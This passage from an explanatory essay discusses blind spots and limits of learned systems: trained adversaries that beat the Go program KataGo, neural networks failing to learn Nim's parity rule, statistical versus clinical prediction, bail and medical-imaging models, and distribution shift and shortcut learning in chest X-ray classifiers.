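| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Tseng and colleagues also found a way to beat the December 2023 network that did not involve rings. One adversary induced KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 at which they consider it superhuman, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

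The nine-round defence began with the 2022 network and alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final version reliably beat the eight attackers it had trained against, but not the ninth. Tseng and colleagues also trained a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the computing used to train the defended program. This attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence made attacks harder.

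To people, the different rings look similar and are equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues observe that an amateur can understand the attack and explain to a novice how to avoid it. But KataGo seems to have learned to recognize particular rings, and training on one shape gave it little protection against others.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether KataGo's convolutional network explains its vulnerability to the cyclic attack. Such a network builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches, and KataGo's developer had suggested that it might learn a local method for deciding whether a group is safe that fails on larger groups. Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a vision transformer from scratch, because a transformer can relate distant points on the board more directly. It won two of three games against professionals, but lost 78% of its games to a version of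 the cyclic attack adapted to it.

This makes it unlikely that convolution is the main cause, though a much deeper transformer or some other design might still do better. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is self-play against a single opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. They suggest training against a more varied population of players, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar. Neither study tested whether that would work in Go.

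Defences could still improve considerably if new attacks took less computing to find. Over the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, and later networks could be harder or easier to beat.

### A rule that the network does not learn

KataGo's weakness involves unusual positions, but learned systems have difficulty with Nim throughout the game. Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Mathematicians have known the perfect strategy since 1901.

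The strategy uses the nim-sum, which comes from writing the heap sizes in binary and checking each column. If a column contains an odd number of 1s, the nim-sum has a 1 there, and if the number is even it has a 0. For heaps of 3, 5 and 7:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The nim-sum is 1. A player facing any nonzero nim-sum can win by moving to a position where it is zero, which here takes removing one counter from any of the three heaps. If the board also had a heap of 1, the ones column would contain four 1s, the nim-sum would be zero, and the player to move would lose against a perfect opponent.

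The rule works because every move changes exactly one heap. If all the columns are even, the nim-sum is zero, and changing one heap must make at least one column odd. If some column is odd, the player can always reduce one of the heaps to make every column even again. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps returning the nim-sum to zero eventually takes the last counter.

Parity, meaning whether a count is odd or even, is difficult to learn from examples because partial information doesn't help. Suppose a game starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and someone later covers the heap that started with 9. It could now contain anything from 0 to 9 counters. Exactly one of those ten sizes makes the nim-sum zero, whatever the other four heaps are, so the visible heaps give no clue about who is winning. In chess or Go, by contrast, a player who can see most of the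 board can usually make a reasonable guess.

In *Impartial Games* (2022; final version in *Machine Learning*, 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim. They used boards with five heaps (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters), six heaps (adding one of 11) and seven heaps (adding one of 13). The network was recurrent, meaning that it read the board as a sequence and carried a memory from one item to the next. Because the right answer is known for every Nim position, they could check the network directly as well as count its wins.

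| Heaps | Possible positions | How often the network judged the winner correctly | Network's choice of move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | About 90% | Much better than random |
| 6 | 46,080 | Over 60% | Better than random, by less |
| 7 | 645,120 | About 50% | Almost the same as random |

The 90% accuracy is weak evidence of learning, because exactly one in ten of the five-heap positions is lost for the player to move, so a program that always answered "winning" would also be right 90% of the time. The network's choice of moves is better evidence that it had learned something on the smallest board. On seven heaps it had learned very little, even though a computer can easily store the answer to all 645,120 positions.

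Search can fail to correct a network's errors, as individual positions show. On the five-heap starting board, the winning move is to take the whole heap of 9, leaving 1, 3, 5 and 7, and the network gave that move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the 9, but the network gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight. In more than 4 million visits, the search tried the winning move only about nine times and never identified it as winning. In a six-heap position where the network favored the wrong move less strongly, the search found the winning move, but only after tens of thousands of visits. On the seven-heap starting board, it found none of the three winning moves in over 4 million visits.

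AlphaZero's training loop broke down on larger boards because the network gave the search too little guidance to find better moves. Weak players also lose many games from winning positions, so many early training examples are labeled with the wrong result. Earlier work found that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a model trained on parity doing no better than guessing.

Zhou and Riis ran two more experiments to check that parity was the problem. They first replaced the networks with lookup tables, which store a separate entry for each position and do not generalize. With the same training on five heaps, the table chose the best move about twice as often as the network had. They then changed the rules so that each player owned certain heaps and could take counters only from those. The best strategy in that game is to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within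 ten rounds of training.

Together these experiments are good evidence that parity caused much of the trouble, but the table experiment covered only the smallest board, and the altered game is easier in other ways besides lacking parity. Training also used only 50 to 100 visits per move, compared with AlphaZero's 800. Zhou and Riis did not try every plausible network or training method, and they say they were not trying to prove that AlphaZero's approach could never master Nim.

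They also propose two levels of mastery. A "champion" gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, perhaps by steering the game towards positions it knows. An "expert" finds the best move in every legal position.

A board with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1 illustrates the difference between a champion and an expert. The winning first move is to take both counters from the heap of 2. Every move after that removes one of the 100 remaining heaps, so the first player takes the last one. A program can be a champion here by remembering that one move. To be an expert, it must also play correctly when some of the heaps of 1 are gone and the heap of 2 is still there. This requires computing parity, because it must take both counters from the heap of 2 if an even number of single counters remain, and just one if an odd number remain.

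Riis (2024) turns this example into a proof in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*. Networks with a fixed number of layers, whose weights and thresholds come from a fixed, limited range of values, can compute only what a class of shallow logic circuits called AC<sup>0</sup> can compute. A classic theorem shows that these circuits must become enormous to compute parity as inputs get longer. Therefore, no reasonably sized network of this kind can play every Nim position perfectly if it sees only the current board.

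His main remedy is to show the network two boards, one from before the opponent's move and one from after it. Write *a* ⊕ *b* for the nim-sum of *a* and *b*. If the nim-sum was zero before the opponent changed a heap from *x* to *x*′, the new nim-sum *s* is

$$s = 0\oplus x\oplus x' = x\oplus x'$$

The network only has to process the one heap that changed. Suppose a player facing 3, 5 and 7 takes one counter from the 7, leaving 3, 5 and 6, with a nim-sum of zero. The opponent then reduces the 5 to 4. Since 5 ⊕ 4 = 1, the player needs a move that also changes the nim-sum by 1. Reducing the 3 to 2 does this and returns the nim-sum to zero, leaving 2, 4 and 6.

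Riis tested this on boards of 20 heaps, with a million training examples that included the correct replies. The network given two boards learned to restore the nim-sum to zero. The network given only the current board did not, and it tends to stay near chance, according to *NIM*, a teaching page from Riis's university, Queen Mary University of London.

The method works only if the earlier nim-sum was zero, so it cannot find the first winning move from an arbitrary position. With a single heap of 2, for example, there is no earlier board to compare. Riis shows that a program that defaults to taking one counter will lose, although taking both would win immediately. The experiment also supplied the correct replies, which a self-play program would have to discover. The remedy makes the rule easier to learn, but someone who already knew the mathematics had to design it.

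The proof does not fully explain the earlier failure either. Riis also shows that a recurrent network could keep a running nim-sum as it reads the heaps one by one. Zhou and Riis used a recurrent network, so it probably failed because training did not find the right computation, not because the network could not perform it. Riis cautions that his theorem covers only a restricted model and is not a guide to what ordinary networks can learn in practice.

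### When a gap matters

A program can have gaps like these and still defeat nearly everyone. The chess program Stockfish has a rating of about 3,700, while the highest rating any person has reached is 2,882. If the ratings are directly comparable, the best human player in history would score about one point in a hundred games against Stockfish. The comparison is rough because people and chess programs rarely play each other in rated games, but Stockfish is clearly stronger.

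People can judge some chess positions better than Stockfish. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces has arranged them so that the other side cannot break through. A person can often see that the game is a draw. Stockfish may count the extra pieces and report a winning advantage until its search approaches the limit set by the fifty-move rule, which allows a draw after each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Leela Chess Zero, which follows AlphaZero's design, does no better on these positions.

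The gap has survived partly because it weakens the program so little. Stockfish's developers test proposed changes by having versions of the program play each other. Fortresses are rare, and code to detect them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Some people generalize from this that an AI system could overpower humans in a conflict while still failing at puzzles humans find easy.

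Search also corrects many of a chess network's mistakes. Zhou and Riis tested Leela on a chess position built to imitate a small game of Nim. Its network gave a probability of 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one, but the search corrected this almost at once. In a position from a game against Stockfish, however, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. Stockfish's kind of search would normally find it almost instantly. *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Queen Mary University of London's announcement of the Nim study, says the results do not diminish what self-play programs have achieved in chess and Go.

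As the Stockfish argument holds, a blind spot is little evidence of a program's overall strength. How much it matters depends mainly on how easily play can reach it and how much a mistake there affects the result. To exploit a fortress, a person must first survive long enough to build one against a far stronger player, and usually gets only a draw. KataGo's attackers could bring about a ring in most games, and they won by doing so. On a large Nim board, ordinary positions already require the rule that the network has not learned, so nobody has to steer the game toward the blind spot.

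A long record of wins cannot show which of these situations a program is in. KataGo would have looked like a champion, in Zhou and Riis's sense, to almost anyone who played it before 2022. Researchers found its weakness by training an opponent specifically to look for one.

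## Why statistical prediction often beats professional judgement

Formulas fitted to records of past patients or borrowers are the simplest task-specific learned systems. They were matching or beating professionals at prediction decades before any program played Go well, even though their developers, like psychiatrists, judges and loan officers, had no exact simulator of the kind AlphaZero practised on.

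### Meehl's question and the count of studies

In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, a professional thinks about the facts and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a fixed rule turns the facts into a forecast, so anyone who applies it to the same facts gets the same answer. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of Meehl's work, credits him with making this comparison central to applied psychology.

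The comparison concerns only how the facts are combined, and professionals may still supply them. Aegisdottir (2006) gives the example of a clinician who rates an impression that a client may be suicidal on a numerical scale, so that a formula can combine it with other data. In one of the roughly 20 comparisons available by 1954, a formula predicted how psychiatric patients would fare after shock therapy much better than the psychiatric staff did, even though its inputs were vague impressions of the sort the staff formed every day.

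The best-known count is a meta-analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, published by William Grove and colleagues in 2000. On average, statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate than those of professionals. Depending on the analysis, the statistical method did substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the professionals in 6–16%. Meehl's 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, puts the share of studies favouring professionals at no more than 5%. The two estimates probably differ because they require different margins before counting one method as better.

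Roughly half the studies were therefore close to ties, so "formulas beat experts" is too strong a summary. But a tie is a fairly good result for a formula, which costs almost nothing to apply once built. Many of the winning formulas were also simple, often a weighted sum of a few numbers that a clerk could work out by hand.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a typical case from the University of Oregon, where academic staff rated 111 graduate students in psychology some time after admission. A formula used each student's entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. Its predictions correlated at 0.38 with the later ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at 0.19.

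This example is weaker than it looks. Because the committee's rating scale had changed, Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the committee's figure. All the students had also been admitted, so the committee had already turned away the applicants it rated lowest. Its ratings of the remaining students therefore covered a narrow range, which tends to lower their correlation with anything. This probably affected the formula's predictions less, since the committee had not used the formula to choose students. The same problem is more serious in research on bail.

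### What consistency is worth

Dawes argues that formulas often beat experts because experts are good at knowing which facts matter but poor at combining them. In a study of Hodgkin's disease that he cites, expert doctors recorded features of 193 patients' biopsies and then rated the overall severity of each patient's disease. These ratings had almost no relationship with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did predict survival.

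Psychologists use the lens model to separate the reasons for a result like this. Suppose a professional forecasts the outcome of many cases from a fixed list of facts. Fit one weighted sum of those facts to the outcomes, and another to the professional's forecasts. If accuracy *r* is the correlation between the forecasts and the outcomes, a simplified form of the lens-model equation is

$$r = G\times R_e\times R_s$$

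*R<sub>e</sub>*, the predictability of the outcome, is the correlation between the outcomes and the weighted sum that fits them best. *R<sub>s</sub>*, the professional's consistency, is the correlation between the forecasts and the weighted sum that fits them best. *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums, which equals 1 if the professional gives the facts the right relative weights.

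The equation follows from splitting the outcomes and the forecasts each into a weighted sum of the facts and a leftover part. When the weights are the best-fitting ones, the leftover part is uncorrelated with the facts. If the two leftover parts are also uncorrelated with each other, forecasts and outcomes can be correlated only through the two sums. The full equation has an extra term for cases where the leftover parts are correlated, as they would be if the professional knew something that the weighted sum missed.

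Take a professional with *G* = 0.9 and a consistency of 0.8, who is forecasting an outcome with a predictability of 0.7:

| Source of the forecast | *G* | *R<sub>e</sub>* | *R<sub>s</sub>* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professional | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| A formula that imitates the professional | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.63 |
| A formula fitted to the outcomes | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.70 |

The imitating formula weights the facts just as the professional does, so it does better only because it applies those weights the same way every time. In this example, about two-thirds of the fitted formula's advantage comes from consistency and the rest from better weights.

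Real professionals are inconsistent for ordinary reasons, such as tiredness or the influence of the previous case. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan notes that the same criminal-court judge treats cases differently from day to day. But under the equation, a professional who makes a sensible exception that no weighted sum can express is also inconsistent. Such exceptions are worth keeping, and a later section discusses them.

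A formula that imitates professionals usually beats them, as we would expect if inconsistency is a large part of the problem. Dawes reports that such formulas outperformed 26 of 29 clinical psychologists at telling neurosis from psychosis using a personality test. In another study, psychology students at the University of Illinois predicted other students' grades, and each did worse than the formula built from their own predictions.

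Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three loan officers used financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, and the formulas that imitated them classified 72% correctly. A later analysis of the same data found that, after rescaling the ratios, some of which had extreme values, 72% of the formulas beat the officers they imitated. The result evidently depends a good deal on how the analyst prepares the numbers.

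### How little the weights matter

Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan went further and discarded the professionals' weights. They put all the facts on a common scale and made sure each one counted in the right direction, so that higher grades, for instance, always raised a student's predicted performance. Then they drew the sizes of the weights at random, 10,000 times for each study. They also tried giving every fact the same weight. The table shows the correlations between predictions and outcomes.

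| Prediction | People | Formulas imitating them | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

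Random weights did about as well as the people's own weights, or better. In these studies, the people's useful knowledge was mainly which facts to look at and whether each one should raise or lower the prediction. Their views about how much each fact should count added little.

Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same facts tend to rank cases in much the same order. Suppose two facts *X* and *Y* are on the same scale and unrelated. If one formula counts *Y* twice as heavily as *X* and another does the reverse, their outputs still have a correlation of 0.80. The correlation is higher if the facts are positively related, as test scores and grades usually are.

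Equal weights beat fitted weights in three of the four rows, although the two rows on grades concern the same 90 students, so they are not really separate evidence. The weights that work best on a small sample partly reflect chance features of that sample, so they can do worse on new cases. Dawes puts the threshold for fitting weights at about 15 or 20 cases for each fact in the formula. The grades study had 90 students and ten facts, or nine students per fact, and equal weights did slightly better. The study of neurosis and psychosis had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score, and fitted weights were clearly better. A lender with a million past loans therefore has little reason to use equal weights.

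The averages in the table could hide a few outstanding experts. Dawes checked this for the 29 psychologists and found that five beat the equal-weights formula but none beat the fitted one. Ranking the 60 firms by their ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% of them correctly, and only nine of the 43 loan officers did better. The average officer misclassified fewer than four more firms than the ratio did, so this result does not show that the ratio is the best way to predict bankruptcy.

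### Bail decisions and the missing outcomes

After an arrest in the United States, a judge must decide whether to release the defendant until trial. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) asked whether a machine-learning program could improve these decisions. Using records of about 750,000 defendants in New York City from 2008 to 2013, they trained the program to predict who would fail to appear in court if released. In their main results, "crime" means this failure to appear.

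In one simulation, following the program's ranking of risk cut crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. The researchers report that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that they could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities. Mullainathan, one of the researchers, says judges release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones.

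Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Judges see things that the records leave out, such as a defendant's behaviour in the courtroom. If they use this information well, the people they jail will be riskier than released people with identical records, and a program trained only on released people will underestimate how risky the jailed people are. The lender in the first section had a similar gap in its records.

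Court records can't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge and a strict judge each handle 100 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 80. The program then hypothetically jails the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90, which leaves 80 released people in each group. Because the lenient judge actually released all 80 people in the first group, the records show how they behaved. If fewer of them missed court than among the strict judge's 80, the program chose better people to jail than the strict judge did.

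This comparison can test only decisions to jail more people. The largest simulated gains also involve releasing people whom judges had jailed, so they depend on an assumption about how those people would have behaved. Some of the judges' apparent errors may also reflect different priorities, since a judge may worry more about a rare violent offence than about a missed court date. The results for violent crime and race partly address this objection, but they cannot cover every aim a judge might reasonably have.

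The study is good evidence that judges' rankings of risk could be much better, but weaker evidence of how much a court would gain, because no court followed the program's advice. The car-loan experiment in the first section is stronger in this respect, since the lender let the machine make decisions.

Other research on criminal risk found no advantage for algorithms. In an experiment by Dressel and Farid, people with no legal training predicted reoffending as accurately as statistical algorithms. According to *Psychological AI*, the commercial tool COMPAS, which has more than 130 undisclosed variables, is no more accurate than poorly paid online workers with little or no experience of the task.

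Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. When they changed the conditions, algorithms beat people on three other datasets, with an especially large lead when people were not told after each answer whether it was right. Algorithms also did better than people when both had more risk factors to consider.

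Immediate feedback is rare in professional work, so the altered conditions seem closer to a real court than the original ones. Feedback can also mislead. Dawes gives the example of a waiter who decides that some customers will tip badly, serves them less attentively and gets the small tips he expected. An admissions officer can be misled in a similar way, because a good graduate programme helps its students succeed.

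### Reading scans without a doctor

Programs that read medical images use thousands or millions of pixel values, so a weighted sum of a few facts is not enough. Doctors usually find pancreatic cancer late. *Artificial intelligence and radiologists in pancreatic cancer detection using standard of care CT scans* (Alves et al., 2025) describes PANORAMA, a large study that compared a program working alone with 68 radiologists.

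The researchers developed the program on scans from 2,310 patients in the Netherlands and the United States, according to The ASCO Post's *Pancreatic Cancer Detection*. They tested it on 1,130 patients at five centres in the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway. Sweden and Norway had supplied none of the training data. The radiologists read the scans of 391 of the test patients, 144 of whom had the cancer.

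On those 391 patients, the program scored 0.92 and the radiologists averaged 0.88 on a measure called the area under the curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with cancer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The program's lead over the average radiologist was too large to put down to chance, but the best of the 68 radiologists may well have matched the program.

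The result supports only the first of the opening section's three meanings of "better", a higher average score on a fixed test. The study did not measure whether patients lived longer. Alves and colleagues say the program could improve outcomes, which is a reasonable hope, but a trial would be needed to confirm it.

The mix of patients also affects how many of a program's alarms are correct. In the comparison with radiologists, 37% of the patients had cancer. Suppose a program catches 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients. With the study's mix, nearly three-quarters of its alarms would be correct. If only 1 in 100 patients had cancer, it would raise 2,070 alarms for every 10,000 scans, and only 90 of them, about 4%, would be correct. The area under the curve would be the same in both settings, although doctors in the second would face far more false alarms for each cancer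 caught.

### Outcomes that past data predict poorly

Dawes argued for using a formula in graduate admissions. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.4 with later ratings, compared with 0.2 for the committee's. A dean dismissed the improvement, saying "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in the ratings and the committee for 4%, and asked why anyone assumed that the other 84% was predictable.

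*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes a much larger test of that question, the Fragile Families Challenge. The data came from a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Researchers interviewed the children, their parents and their teachers, and visited the families' homes. Participants in the challenge received 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the years from birth to age nine.

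The task was to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted, and whether the main carer had lost a job. Participants saw the outcomes for half the families and predicted them for the rest, some of whom formed a held-out test set. In all, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, and many used complex machine-learning methods.

Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions with *R*², which is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for every family and 1 for a perfect model. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organisers also built a simple formula with four predictors. Three described the mother at the child's birth (her race or ethnicity, marital status and education), and the fourth was the outcome itself, or something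 close to it, when the child was nine. The best submissions were only slightly more accurate than this formula, and many were less accurate.

The lens model helps to explain why better methods gained so little. However well a method combines the facts, its accuracy is limited by how well those facts predict the outcome. An *R*² of 0.05 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. If the outcome is only that predictable, raising a forecaster's consistency from 0.8 to 1 increases accuracy only from 0.16 to 0.20, with *G* at 0.9 as before.

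The pattern of errors also suggests that the data limited accuracy more than the methods did. The teams used very different techniques, but for every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. Errors depended much more on the family than on the technique. Unusual cases were the hardest to predict, such as children with very high or very low grades and families who had been evicted. These are often the people a social worker would most want to identify.

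Some of the missing information may have been impossible to collect by age nine, because illnesses, job losses and new friendships in the next six years had not happened yet. Other facts may have existed but not appeared in any survey answer. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 families at length to look for such causes, and they think their findings may apply broadly (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). The number of families could also have limited the complex methods. With about 2,100 training families and nearly 13,000 variables, a complex model has little chance to learn a subtle pattern reliably, and a much larger dataset might give it more of an advantage.

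A model can be more useful than its low *R*² suggests, particularly when it predicts rare events. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes* notes that only 6% of the families in the training data had been evicted, compared with 21% whose main carer had been laid off, which makes the *R*² scores for the two outcomes hard to compare. Suppose a model correctly identifies the tenth of families who have a 24% risk of eviction, while the rest have a 4% risk. Its *R*² would be only about 0.06, yet a charity with money to help a few families would find it valuable. It would be a poor basis for taking action against anyone, since 76% of the families it flagged would not be evicted, and 60% of evictions would be among families it had not flagged.

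No social workers or teachers made forecasts in the Challenge, so it did not test whether they would have done better or worse than the models. It does show that a large dataset and a modern method are not enough to make an outcome predictable. Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check how accurate a complex model is in their own setting, and whether it beats a simple formula or an expert by enough to justify the cost.

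They also stress that predictability varies with the outcome and the data, and some later work has been more encouraging. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* used essays by members of a British cohort born in 1958 to predict their cognitive ability and education. The essays contained information that the usual survey questions miss, though the researchers question how far the result would apply to pupils today.

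## Why professional prediction systems fail in new places and uses

Most studies in the previous section tested formulas on cases much like those used to fit them. But a hospital that buys a prediction system usually gets one built from the records of other hospitals' patients, and its doctors may use the output for a decision that those records cannot inform. Either difference can make a system with excellent test scores unreliable, or even dangerous.

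### What can change between two hospitals

Write *x* for the facts a system receives about a patient and *y* for the outcome it predicts. The training distribution covers both, and there are two ways to split it:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the distribution changes. One part is *P*(*y* | *x*), the chance of each outcome *y* for patients with the facts *x*. Another is *P*(*x* | *y*), how often each set of facts *x* occurs among patients with the outcome *y*.

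In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but their relation to the outcome stays the same. For example, a hospital may treat older patients than the hospitals that supplied the training data, while an 80-year-old with given test results faces the same risk in either place. The system can still make errors if its training data included few 80-year-olds.

In a prevalence shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but the patients who have it look the same as before, and so do those who don't.

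In a concept shift, the same facts about a case come to predict a different outcome. Tian (2024) calls this "posterior drift" in *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides. For example, a better treatment can lower the death rate among patients whose records look just like those of earlier patients. Even a model that fitted the old records perfectly would then overestimate the newer patients' risk of death.

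As in the pancreatic cancer example, a prevalence shift can make most of a system's alarms false. Suppose a test flags 90% of patients who have a disease (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those who don't (its specificity). The table shows the results when a hospital tests 1,000 patients.

| | 20% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 180 | 18 |
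| False alarms | 80 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 69% | 16% |

If only the prevalence has changed, a hospital can correct the probabilities with Bayes's rule. The odds that an alarm is correct were 180 to 80, or 2.25. The odds that any patient has the disease fell from 0.25 to about 0.02, which is roughly 0.082 times the old odds. Multiplying 2.25 by 0.082 gives odds of about 0.18, or a probability of about 16%. Doctors then know how likely an alarm is to be correct, but they still get 98 false ones.

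Real hospitals usually differ in several ways at once. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images showed signs of pneumonia. With the alarm threshold set to catch 95% of cases, 48% of the alarms were correct. On images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where only 1.2% showed pneumonia, only 1.4% of the alarms were correct when the threshold was again set to catch 95% of cases. The lower prevalence alone would have reduced the figure to about 2%, so the network's poorer performance on NIH images explains only a small part of the drop.

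### What theory can guarantee

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do in a new setting. Let *R<sub>P</sub>*(*f*) be the error rate of a model *f* in the old setting and *R<sub>Q</sub>*(*f*) its error rate in the new one. Let *H* be the set of all models that the training method could have produced. Then

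$$R_Q(f)\le R_P(f)+\tfrac12\,d_{H\Delta H}(P,Q)+\lambda$$

The middle term measures the distance between the two settings. Any two models in *H* disagree at some rate in each setting, and half of *d* is the largest gap between those two rates for any pair of models. The last term, *λ*, is the best joint error, the lowest total that any single model in *H* can achieve when its error rates in the old and new settings are added.

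To prove the bound, let *g* be the model with the lowest joint error. In the new setting, *f*'s error rate is at most its rate of disagreement with *g* plus *g*'s error rate. That disagreement rate is at most ½*d* higher than in the old setting, by the definition of the distance. In the old setting, the disagreement rate is at most the sum of the two models' error rates. Adding these inequalities gives the bound.

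If a model's error rate is 5% at the old hospital, half the distance is 0.10, and *λ* is 0.04, then its error rate at the new hospital is at most 19%. The result is attractive because developers can estimate the distance without knowing any outcomes at the new hospital.

The bound is often too loose to certify a deployment. Nobody can calculate *λ* without outcomes from the new hospital, so developers have to assume that it is small. That assumption is wrong after a large concept shift, because no single model can be accurate in both places.

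The distance is also a worst case over every pair of models in *H*, and neural networks are flexible enough to make it large. Zech and colleagues trained one to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Suppose *H* contains a network like this, which outputs "yes" for NIH images, and another that always outputs "no". The two disagree on nearly every NIH image and almost no Mount Sinai image, so half the distance is above 0.99. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is no more than about 100%, which is true of any model.

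Estimating the distance from a limited number of cases adds a further term:

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}}$$

*m* is the number of cases from each setting, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the bound fails. *D* is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in *H* can label in every possible way. The pneumonia network had about 7 million adjustable numbers. If *D* is roughly that large, which is only a guess, the term is about 286 with 30,000 images per hospital. Since no error rate can exceed 1, the bound would then place no useful limit on the error.

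A system may still work in a new setting when the bound on its error is loose, since its true error rate may be far below the bound. Ben-David and colleagues can give only a weak guarantee because they assume almost nothing about how the two settings are related.

### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Zech and colleagues also trained a neural network on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its area under the curve (AUC), the measure used in the pancreatic cancer study, was 0.931 on new images from those two sources and 0.815 on images from a third source, a group of Indiana hospitals.

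The score of 0.931 was misleading even before the system moved, so the lower score afterward doesn't simply reflect lost accuracy. The same network scored 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. Mount Sinai supplied more than 90% of the pneumonia images, and the NIH supplied about 80% of the images without pneumonia. A rule that ignored the lungs and rated every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient scored 0.861. The network could identify the hospital, so it could use the same shortcut, which doesn't help rank patients within one hospital.

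To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues varied how common pneumonia was in each hospital's training images while keeping the overall rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

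The more strongly the hospital correlated with the diagnosis, the better the network did on the joint test, but its performance in Indiana did not improve. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia, but the pattern on the joint test is clear.

Some of the cues were easy to find, such as the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, which varies in style between hospitals. But most parts of the image were enough on their own to identify an NIH X-ray. Even within Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency department images from ward images every time. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards, so a network could use the department as a clue to the diagnosis even if it was trained and tested at one hospital.

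Early systems for detecting COVID-19 from X-rays had an even easier shortcut. Developers often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative ones from another, so a system could use any difference between the sources to tell them apart. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a system with 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative images from the NIH. It did well on held-out images, but lost half its predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain.

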